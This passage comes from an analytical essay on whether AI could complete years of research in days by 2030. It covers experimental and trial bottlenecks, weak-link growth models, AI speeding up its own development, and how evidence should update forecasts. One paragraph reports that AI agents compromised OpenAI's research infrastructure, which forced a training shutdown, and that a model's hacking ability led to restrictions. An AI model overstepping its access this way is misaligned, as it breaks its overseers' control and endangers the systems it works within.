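It is therefore much easier for AI to finish the work in months, the slow end of LEAP's "days, weeks, or months", than in days. A five-year project finished in six months can still include waits that add up to a tenth of its original length.

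Only waits that hold up the rest of the project count towards the share. If an engineer writes her report while a battery charges, the charging delays the project only if it takes longer than the report. The formula also assumes that the project keeps the same steps, but a clever researcher may find a way to skip one. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about how many steps AI could skip.

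### Where the waiting comes from

The waits have different causes, and more intelligence helps with some of them much more than with others.

| Cause | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and biological growth | Charging and draining a battery 1,000 times, at four hours a cycle, takes 167 days | Predicting the later cycles from the early ones |
| Clinical trials | Three phases that average 9.2 years in total | Overlapping the phases; drugs with larger effects |
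| Manufacturing | An advanced computer chip spends about three months in the factory | Fewer processing steps; less queuing between machines |
| Scarce computing power | Jobs wait for free chips | More chips, which someone has to make first |
| Approvals | An average of 1.3 years from the last trial to a drug's approval | A decision by the regulator or a change in the law |
| People's time to check and decide | A result waits for the one expert who can judge it | More reviewers, or checks by computer |

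The figures for trials and approvals come from background information that Murphy and colleagues gave LEAP's panelists. The trade association BIO had analysed 6,151 cases between 2011 and 2020 in which a drug moved to its next phase. On average, phase I took 2.3 years, phase II 3.6, phase III 3.3 and approval 1.3, for a total of 10.5 years. The averages come from different sets of drugs, so the total may not match any single drug's timeline.

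Testing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took far longer than designing it. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled the vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The final trial began on 27 July and gave its first results on 16 November, and the US authorised emergency use on 18 December.

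The whole sequence took 342 days, and only two of them went to design, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved 0.6% of the time. But people can shorten these waits a great deal when they want to, as they did here, taking about an eleventh of the average 10.5 years. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the virus was so widespread that enough volunteers caught it within months. Years of earlier research on related viruses also helped.

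Even so, some of the delay was unavoidable. Volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart, and the trial's main comparison counted infections from 14 days after the second dose, so that comparison would have taken at least six weeks regardless of how much money or intelligence was available.

Engineering has similar waits. Boeing launched the 787 airliner in April 2004 and delivered the first one in September 2011, 89 months later. Flight testing took 20 of those months, from the first flight in December 2009 to certification in August 2011. If AI had done everything else instantly, the project would have been a little over four times as fast. Boeing was already testing six aircraft in parallel. A better design might have helped more, because an electrical fire in November 2010 grounded the test fleet for about six weeks.

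### What the waits imply for 2030

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that any drug approved by 2030 after normal trials is already in development. AI may contribute to the drug pipeline by then, but under current rules its contributions are unlikely to have led to approved drugs. Epoch AI expects the largest benefits in fields with fewer experimental bottlenecks, such as software and mathematics, and expects physical research to advance proportionally less than digital research.

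LEAP's experts disagree widely about how long the delay will last. Murphy and colleagues asked them what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. The top quarter of experts expected more than half, and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. Part of that gap must come from different views of AI, but an expert who expects excellent AI would also give a low figure if they expected trials to take ten years.

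### The economists' version: weak links

Economists have a similar argument about whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat output as the joint product of many tasks, all of them necessary. In its simplest form their equation is

$$Y=\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},\qquad \sigma<1.$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes, so even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would only equal the output of that one task, the weakest link.

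Amdahl's law turns out to be a special case. If $\sigma$ is one half, the equation becomes

$$Y=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/Y_i}.$$

Suppose ten tasks are equally important and each has fixed resources. Making nine of them a thousand times as productive multiplies output by 9.9, the same factor as in the five-year project.

But the answer depends heavily on $\sigma$. If nine of the ten tasks become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of $10^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. This factor is 1.8 when $\sigma$ is 0.2, 10 when it is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.8. The best evidence Jones and Tonetti cite on a related quantity, how easily capital replaces labour, is an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. Nobody has measured the figure for an economy in which AI does most of the thinking, where it could well be different.

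Their model also offers a reason why automation has mattered so much in the past. In the model, firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people. The switch brings no immediate gain because the costs are equal at that point. The gain builds afterwards because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

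If AI continues the historical pattern, the model projects that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only once machines take over the last weak links, around 2060.

These dates are tentative. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in their draft may change, and they rely on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call a "heroic measurement". For more extreme results in either direction, they cite 2019 work by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which full automation of both production and research can make growth explode, and a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones in which bottlenecks may restrain growth even when AI automates research and development.

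Charles Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly, but argues that total growth will rise only modestly in the medium term (as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices extremely fast while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

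That example is less useful for judging the rapid-progress scenario, because the scenario assumes that AI can make such decisions too. In the Jones and Tonetti model, the weak links are tasks that people, who improve slowly, still do. The model's slow growth therefore partly reflects an assumption that AI will take many years to replace people at those tasks. Believers in the scenario dispute that assumption. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

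In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor makes the opposite assumption. He expects weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030, but thinks most of them will be things like energy supply instead of human labour. On this view, the main limits on robots are fairly ordinary hardware engineering problems. Even if that is right, replacing all human labour would remove many bottlenecks but not the time a battery test needs for charging cycles or a vaccine trial needs for infections to occur.

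### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people's decisions to use those products), and argues that each stage has its own speed limit.

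Most of the limits in the essay slow the adoption of AI. LEAP's scenarios set adoption aside, so someone could agree with almost everything in the essay and still expect the rapid scenario by 2030.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss one limit that does affect capabilities. Developers have to test products such as self-driving cars in real conditions so that the systems meet failures they can learn from. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The limit is weak if AI can learn most of what it needs from simulated roads or existing data. But if it needs years of real driving, or years of managing real companies, the scenario's robo-taxis and AI chief executives will arrive late.

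In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to software, where few regulations stand in the way. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI shortens the middle layer, but that better models alone will not automate the other two. If deciding and delivering take half of a team's time, then by Amdahl's law even instant programming would only double its speed.

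A Google demonstration in May 2026 shows how the time people spend deciding what to build can be left out of the count. Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. If people spent three weeks on the prompt, the project took more than three weeks, however fast the agents programmed. They still accept the run as further evidence that agent teams can work for very long periods with little or no help.

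The deciding layer may not always need a person. A model that can find a worthwhile problem and write its own specification would speed up that layer too. Fable 5.2's choice of a newsletter business from 22 ideas is a small step in that direction. Learning what customers want may still take time, because customers have to try the product first.

Narayanan's July keynote to a leading machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again expected the large effects to take decades.

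By November the emphasis had shifted towards removing the bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation for this purpose. They complain that people who correctly identify clinical trials as the limit on new medicines tend not to ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by testing drugs in computer models. A bottleneck that looks permanent today may be removed once everything around it is fast. In the five-year example, the slow tenth of the project ends up taking 99% of the time, so everyone involved has a strong reason to speed it up.

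### Can better science shorten the waits?

Optimists have several replies. Each would help, though they mostly turn years into months.

AI could use simulation to predict an experiment's result instead of running it. Suppose experiments take up 60% of a five-year project and simulation replaces 90% of that time. The remaining experiments would still take nearly four months. To finish the project in five days, simulation would have to replace about 99.5% of the experimental time. For the battery, predicting a full life from the first 100 cycles would cut the test from 167 days to 17, which is fast enough for "weeks" but not for "days".

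Simulation also needs data. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) makes a rough guess that AlphaFold's training data took 100,000 years of doctoral work to produce, and notes that AlphaFold solved one of many important problems in biology. No comparable dataset exists on how an entirely new drug behaves in the human body over several years. Creating one would take a long time, although people would have to do it only once.

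Many projects are slow because most of their experiments fail, and AI could speed them up by choosing better experiments. Google's AI co-scientist offered this kind of help when it suggested a good hypothesis. If each round of experiments takes three months and a team needs 20 rounds, the work takes five years. An AI that needed only two rounds would finish in six months, ten times faster. It could not finish in less than three months, because it would need at least one round to find out whether it was right. That minimum is much lower when rounds are short. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, so certain experiments on them take only a night.

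The same limit applies to drug candidates. Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis in which AI-discovered molecules passed phase I 80–90% of the time, compared with very roughly half historically. In phase II they succeeded about 40% of the time, no better than usual. If 58% of drugs then pass phase III, a company would need about five candidates to get one through all three phases, down from nearly nine. That saves a lot of money and effort, but the successful drug still has to go through every phase.

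AI companies or laboratories could test many candidates at once. LEAP's cost condition mentions only computing costs, so paying for 20 laboratories would not clearly violate it. But when experiments run at the same time, researchers can't use the results of one to design the next, and the work still takes at least as long as its longest part. If all three phases of an average drug's trials could start on the same day and approval came instantly, the process would still take 3.6 years.

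Trials could also become shorter if drugs worked better. The number of patients needed in each group of a simple trial is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. (This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence.) A weak drug with $d=0.2$ needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with $d=0.8$ needs 25. Amodei made a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he blamed much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. Recruiting 50 people is far quicker than recruiting 800. But if the question is whether a cancer returns within two years, doctors have to wait two years to know, even with 50 patients.

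**Amodei's estimate.** In the same essay, Amodei guessed that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention similar forecasts by AI leaders, including one of a century of progress in a decade. That forecast and Amodei's both amount to a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, this requires AI to remove or greatly speed up work that now takes at least 90% of research time.

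A tenfold speedup would be extraordinary for medicine, but it would still fall far short of completing years of work in days. A five-year project would take six months, and a typical drug would need about a year to get through its trials and approval. The estimate may not imply even this much speedup for individual projects, because a field can also progress ten times as fast by running ten times as many projects, each as slow as before. So one of the most optimistic well-known forecasts for biology, from someone who expects AI far more capable than today's, supports at most completing years of work in months.

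### Projects with almost nothing to wait for

The formula allows the largest speedup in mathematics, where choosing a problem takes a person very little time and nobody has to build or grow anything. One program needed 28 minutes to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, less than 0.05% of the six weeks spent finding it. That is comfortably below the 0.3% of the work that a five-year project could leave at its original speed if it had to finish in five days.

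How much AI can speed up a software project depends partly on how the software has to be tested. A compiler or a library with precise requirements can go through thousands of automatic tests in an hour. A program for hospitals has to suit nurses who have never seen it, and some faults show up only after weeks of normal use. A company might therefore get a compiler in days but need months for the hospital program, even if the same AI writes both and the code is equally difficult.

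If "days" is taken literally, bottlenecks could make the scenario's claim about research false for most projects but still true for mathematics and much of software. LEAP does not specify how many fields must speed up, so its panel could vote either way on whether that result fits the scenario.

Because LEAP sets regulation and adoption aside, a judge could reasonably ignore the 1.3 years that a finished drug waits for approval. It is harder to justify ignoring the time an experiment takes, because nobody, including the AI, knows whether the drug works until the experiment ends. In the description, autonomous researchers are "creating" bespoke cancer cures, and a lenient judge might count a promising design that an AI produced in a week. A strict judge would want patients who had recovered and stayed well, which takes years to establish for many cancers.

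## Could AI speed up its own development enough?

AI is already speeding up AI research. At Anthropic, the one company where outsiders have measured the effect closely, progress is about twice as fast as before, and most of the gain probably comes from AI. Whether the speedup will compound before 2030 depends mainly on how quickly research hits diminishing returns and how far extra research labour can make up for scarce chips. Estimates of both vary widely.

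Many people who expect the rapid scenario by 2030 assume that AI will increasingly speed up its own development, because current trends alone would leave little time to spare. If AI makes each doubling of its time horizon take less time than the last, it could reach year-long tasks a year or more sooner.

### How the loop works

An AI company's agents write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Some experiments lead to better training methods or data. The company then trains a new model that is more capable than one trained the old way on the same chips, or equally capable but cheaper to run. Either way, the company gains research labour, so the next improvement should come sooner.

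In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe this software loop and two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which AI builds more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories.

A simple model shows when the loop gathers speed. Let $S$ be software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing, and let $R$ be all the research effort spent so far. Suppose each doubling of $R$ yields $r$ doublings of $S$. To double $S$, the company must then multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$. If AI does all the research, doubling $S$ also doubles the effort the company can apply each month. Each doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the previous one, at twice the pace, and the time it takes changes by a factor of

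$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

The table shows how much depends on $r$. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

At $r=1.2$, infinitely many doublings would take just over 27 months, so the mathematical model must break down before then. At $r=0.8$, progress continues but slows unless people add more chips or researchers.

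### How large is r?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, uses values of $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that $r$ starts above 1 and the loop speeds up.

The range is wide because nobody has good records of the research effort behind past improvements in language models. The records are better for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated its $r$ at about 0.8 and found values above 1 for some other kinds of software. A chess program is a poor stand-in for a language model, but the 0.8 estimate is too close to 1.2 to dismiss.

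People who doubt the loop often object that ideas get harder to find. In the best-known example, Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The model already accounts for this, since at $r=1.2$ each doubling of efficiency takes additional effort equal to 78% of all the effort spent before it. The objection is stronger if $r$ falls over time, as it must when the best ideas run out and software approaches the most efficient design possible.

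The distance to that limit matters almost as much as $r$. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts it 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. The effective computing used in training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The estimate came from asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors called the figures especially speculative and accepted that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

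### Forecasts that depend on the loop

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that if AI fully automates AI research, there is a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress means the amount that better software and more computing power have recently produced together in a year, but in the forecast all of it must come from better software.

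At tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings. To fit them into one year at $r=1.2$, the first doubling must take just under two months. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language-model software doubles in efficiency about every eight months, so automation would have to make research about four times as fast at the start. At $r=1$ it would have to be nearly seven times as fast, and at $r=0.8$ about 16 times. The 60% figure therefore depends on a large initial speedup as well as on the loop.

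The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote *AI 2027*, also forecasts when the automation will arrive. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

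A revision that summer put less weight on time horizons. The AI Futures Project had doubts about which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do, and about whether the trend bends upwards. It now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time left is then

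$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\ \text{months},$$

which leads to spring 2028. If uplift was only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the same sum gives spring 2030. The result is therefore fairly robust to the starting level but much less so to the doubling time, which rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. The survey answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months.

Extrapolating revenue gave similar dates to extrapolating time horizons, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

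The revision also predicted slower progress after automation. A better training method helps only once a company trains a model with it, and earlier versions had left out that delay. Halstead added a one-in-four chance that, because of unknown bottlenecks, it would take at least six months to get from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task. All these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo had again moved his forecast towards 2027.

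LEAP's experts expected much less in a survey from November and December 2025, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed to find out what they thought of this feedback loop in AI research. The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, and $32 million in 2040. If AI could replace most of a company's researchers by 2030, its value per employee would probably rise by much more than 40%. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032.

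Valuations are only an indirect sign, since investors could lose interest in AI or a company could keep its staff. The panel also made these forecasts before most of the evidence on the loop existed. Its forecast for a hard coding test in the same survey proved too low within weeks.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers at AI companies have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes a typical experiment as training a model with some change to the method and seeing whether it does better. Nobody can reliably predict which changes will work. If a company added a million AI researchers but no chips, many of them would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

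In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI research eventually goes 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI. Second Thoughts suggests how this might happen: AI chooses experiments that are ten times as informative, learns five times as much from each, avoids the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and runs them with 1/25 of the computing power. Multiplying 10, 5, 2 and 25 gives 2,500. All four gains make better use of chips, and writing code faster provides none of them.

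The central question is how far research labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, the $\sigma$ in the economists' argument about weak links, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic version gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that labour can replace computing fairly easily. Their other version, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra chips.

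The table shows what this disagreement means for a company whose chips stay the same. It uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, which Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
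| 1 | 3.5 times as fast | 45 times as fast |
| 2.6 | 5 times as fast | About 380 times as fast |

Greenblatt's rule of thumb corresponds to an elasticity of 1, where progress grows with labour to the power 0.55. Even this fairly generous assumption weakens the loop. When software efficiency doubles, research speeds up by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, instead of 2. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-0.55}$ times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates only if $r$ is above 1.8. Given Forethought's range for $r$, the chance that it accelerates is about 31%, compared with 58% when chips are no obstacle.

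Two things weaken this conclusion. More efficient software can let the same chips run more experiments, and companies are rapidly buying more chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the same rule would make research 1.6 times as fast each year without any help from AI. But that growth depends on money, electricity and factories, which AI software cannot increase so easily.

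### Trials with programmers

The most careful test of AI's effect on programmers found that it slowed them down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects and asked them to list 246 tasks they already planned to do. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed (range 2% to 39%), but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

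The trial studied early AI tools and people who knew their code extremely well, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. It is still the best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the new one, though the range of uncertainty for each estimate included no effect. By then, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part withheld tasks they wanted to use AI for. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

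The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, and METR thinks its figures are probably too low. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have been part of the problem. METR is redesigning the study, but withholding AI from programmers gets harder as they come to depend on it.

### What people report

Trials have run into problems, so researchers have turned to surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and made their output 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

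The difference matters for the loop. If AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in an hour, she has worked much faster, but she might never have built one without AI, and her project may not need it. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, probably because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain. It could see the output of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

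Companies' surveys of their own staff have been cruder. In spring 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized the figure as unclear, and the rest of its title says that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's timelines. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions.

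### What the companies measured

Records of how much code engineers produce don't depend on memory, but they are an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

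Kwa calculated how much total research output could rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. This hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much, which frees time for everything else, whereas if it is a good substitute, they may just have spent more time coding.

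AI also writes longer code for the same job. If Anthropic's code has lengthened as much as a rough estimate from METR's first trial suggests, the gain could be close to twofold. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's rule, 2.5 times the labour would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, because computing power does not grow with the labour.

METR's November report examined how fast AI was improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their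 estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

A twelvefold gain in labour is hard to reconcile with progress that is 1.9 times as fast, because by Greenblatt's rule it would make progress nearly four times as fast. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive. This estimate is very close to Kwa's, although it is based on test scores and his on lines of code. The true gain by October was probably somewhat higher, because the 1.9 is an average over a year in which the models kept improving, but 12 looks like a large exaggeration.

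Even so, the change within one year was rapid. Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's estimate of the speedup had reached at least 1.5 times by late September, above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's estimate of 1.9 concerns well-specified tasks, where AI improves most easily, which limits what it can support. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic withheld METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report most relevant to whether chips will slow the loop.

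### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI's deadlines for automating research make this feedback loop easier to track. In October 2025, Sam Altman called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own measurements.

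OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a success rate. A month later, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when working unaided, so the intern needs a lot of supervision.

The growth in use is clearer. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, about the same as a $150,000 salary per working day. One researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 a day. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot. Attendance fell at some teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

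Agents still did very little of the high-level planning. People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train a larger model. METR found much the same at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A true AI researcher would have to make such contributions, so the intern is only weak evidence that OpenAI will have one by March 2028.

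Safety problems can also interrupt the loop. On 20 July, after agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it needed for training. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August it restricted work with its new Astra model because it feared the model's hacking skills. The computing used by such models in the affected work fell by 59% in a week. Less advanced models took up about 85% of the computing this freed.

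### Would it be enough by 2030?

Even a modest feedback effect would bring the dates forward considerably. At a steady five months per doubling, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's messy research tasks would reach a person-year in late 2030. If each of the 9.8 doublings needed took 11% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a person-year after 31 months, in May 2029. This calculation treats a doubling of the horizon like a doubling of software efficiency, which is a guess, and it ignores the much shorter 80% horizon.

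Even if AI did speed up its own development, it would improve AI research before it improved anything else. Second Thoughts points out that *AI 2027* leaves almost no time for models to learn from use outside the lab, a process that faster AI research would do little to speed up.

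## What evidence should change the odds

The scenario needs all four premises to hold: AI becomes able to do tasks that take people years, it does them with little help, bottlenecks don't determine how fast the work gets done, and all this happens by about 2030. The odds therefore depend on how likely each premise is and how closely the premises are connected.

### How the premises combine

Suppose someone gives each premise a 70% chance. If the premises are independent, so that learning that one is true would not change the odds of the others, the chance of all four is

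$$0.7^4\approx 24\%.$$

If they stand or fall together, the chance of all four is 70%, the same as for any one of them.

The real figure is probably in between, because the premises share causes. An AI that gets better at catching its own mistakes can complete longer tasks and needs less supervision. It is also more useful in AI research, which could bring the date forward. The link with bottlenecks is weaker, because a better AI may need fewer rounds of experiments, but each round still takes as long as before.

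One way to represent a partial link is to assume a 60% chance that the methods behind recent progress also work on long, messy projects. If they do, each premise is 90% likely, and if they don't, each is 40% likely. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now

$$0.6\times 0.9^4+0.4\times 0.4^4\approx 40\%.$$

Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and on the odds of every premise, yet put the scenario at 24% and 40%. Small differences over the premises also multiply into large differences over the scenario. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%. If the premises are independent, 10% corresponds to a 56% chance for each premise and 30% to a 74% chance, and either of those premise odds would be hard to prove wrong.

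In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They think much of the disagreement is over whether bigger versions of current systems will be enough, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve after reaching human level. LEAP sets aside the spread of AI, which leaves the other two questions.

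How much news should change the odds also depends on how closely the premises are linked. Suppose it became certain that AI will be able to do tasks that take humans years. Someone who treats the premises as independent should raise their estimate from 24% to 34%. Someone who accepts the partial link should raise theirs from 40% to 58%, because the news also makes the other premises more likely.

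### How far one result should move an estimate

The standard rule for updating an estimate uses odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result, if the scenario is coming})}{P(\text{result, if it is not})}.$$

An impressive result should hardly change anyone's estimate if nearly everyone expected it. If someone gives the scenario a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, a result that is 90% likely when the scenario is coming and 80% likely when it isn't raises the estimate only to 22%. A result that is four times as likely when the scenario is coming as when it isn't raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%.

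The absence of a result is also evidence. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if the scenario is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. If the date passes without it, someone who gave the scenario a 20% chance should lower that to about 6%.

Two results count as two pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: a general index of AI capability, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two independent results, each four times as likely if the scenario is coming as if it is not, would raise a 20% probability to 80%. However, the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that people design AI tests with current models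 in mind, so a shared flaw in measurement could explain why the general index and the time horizon rose together. In that case they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the probability would be closer to 50%. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which would be a real improvement but still a single cause.

People can also disagree about what a result means. In LEAP's survey on AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters who gave similar numbers often had very different reasons. Some thought the high valuations of AI companies were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. Both groups could see a further rise in valuations as confirmation of their view.

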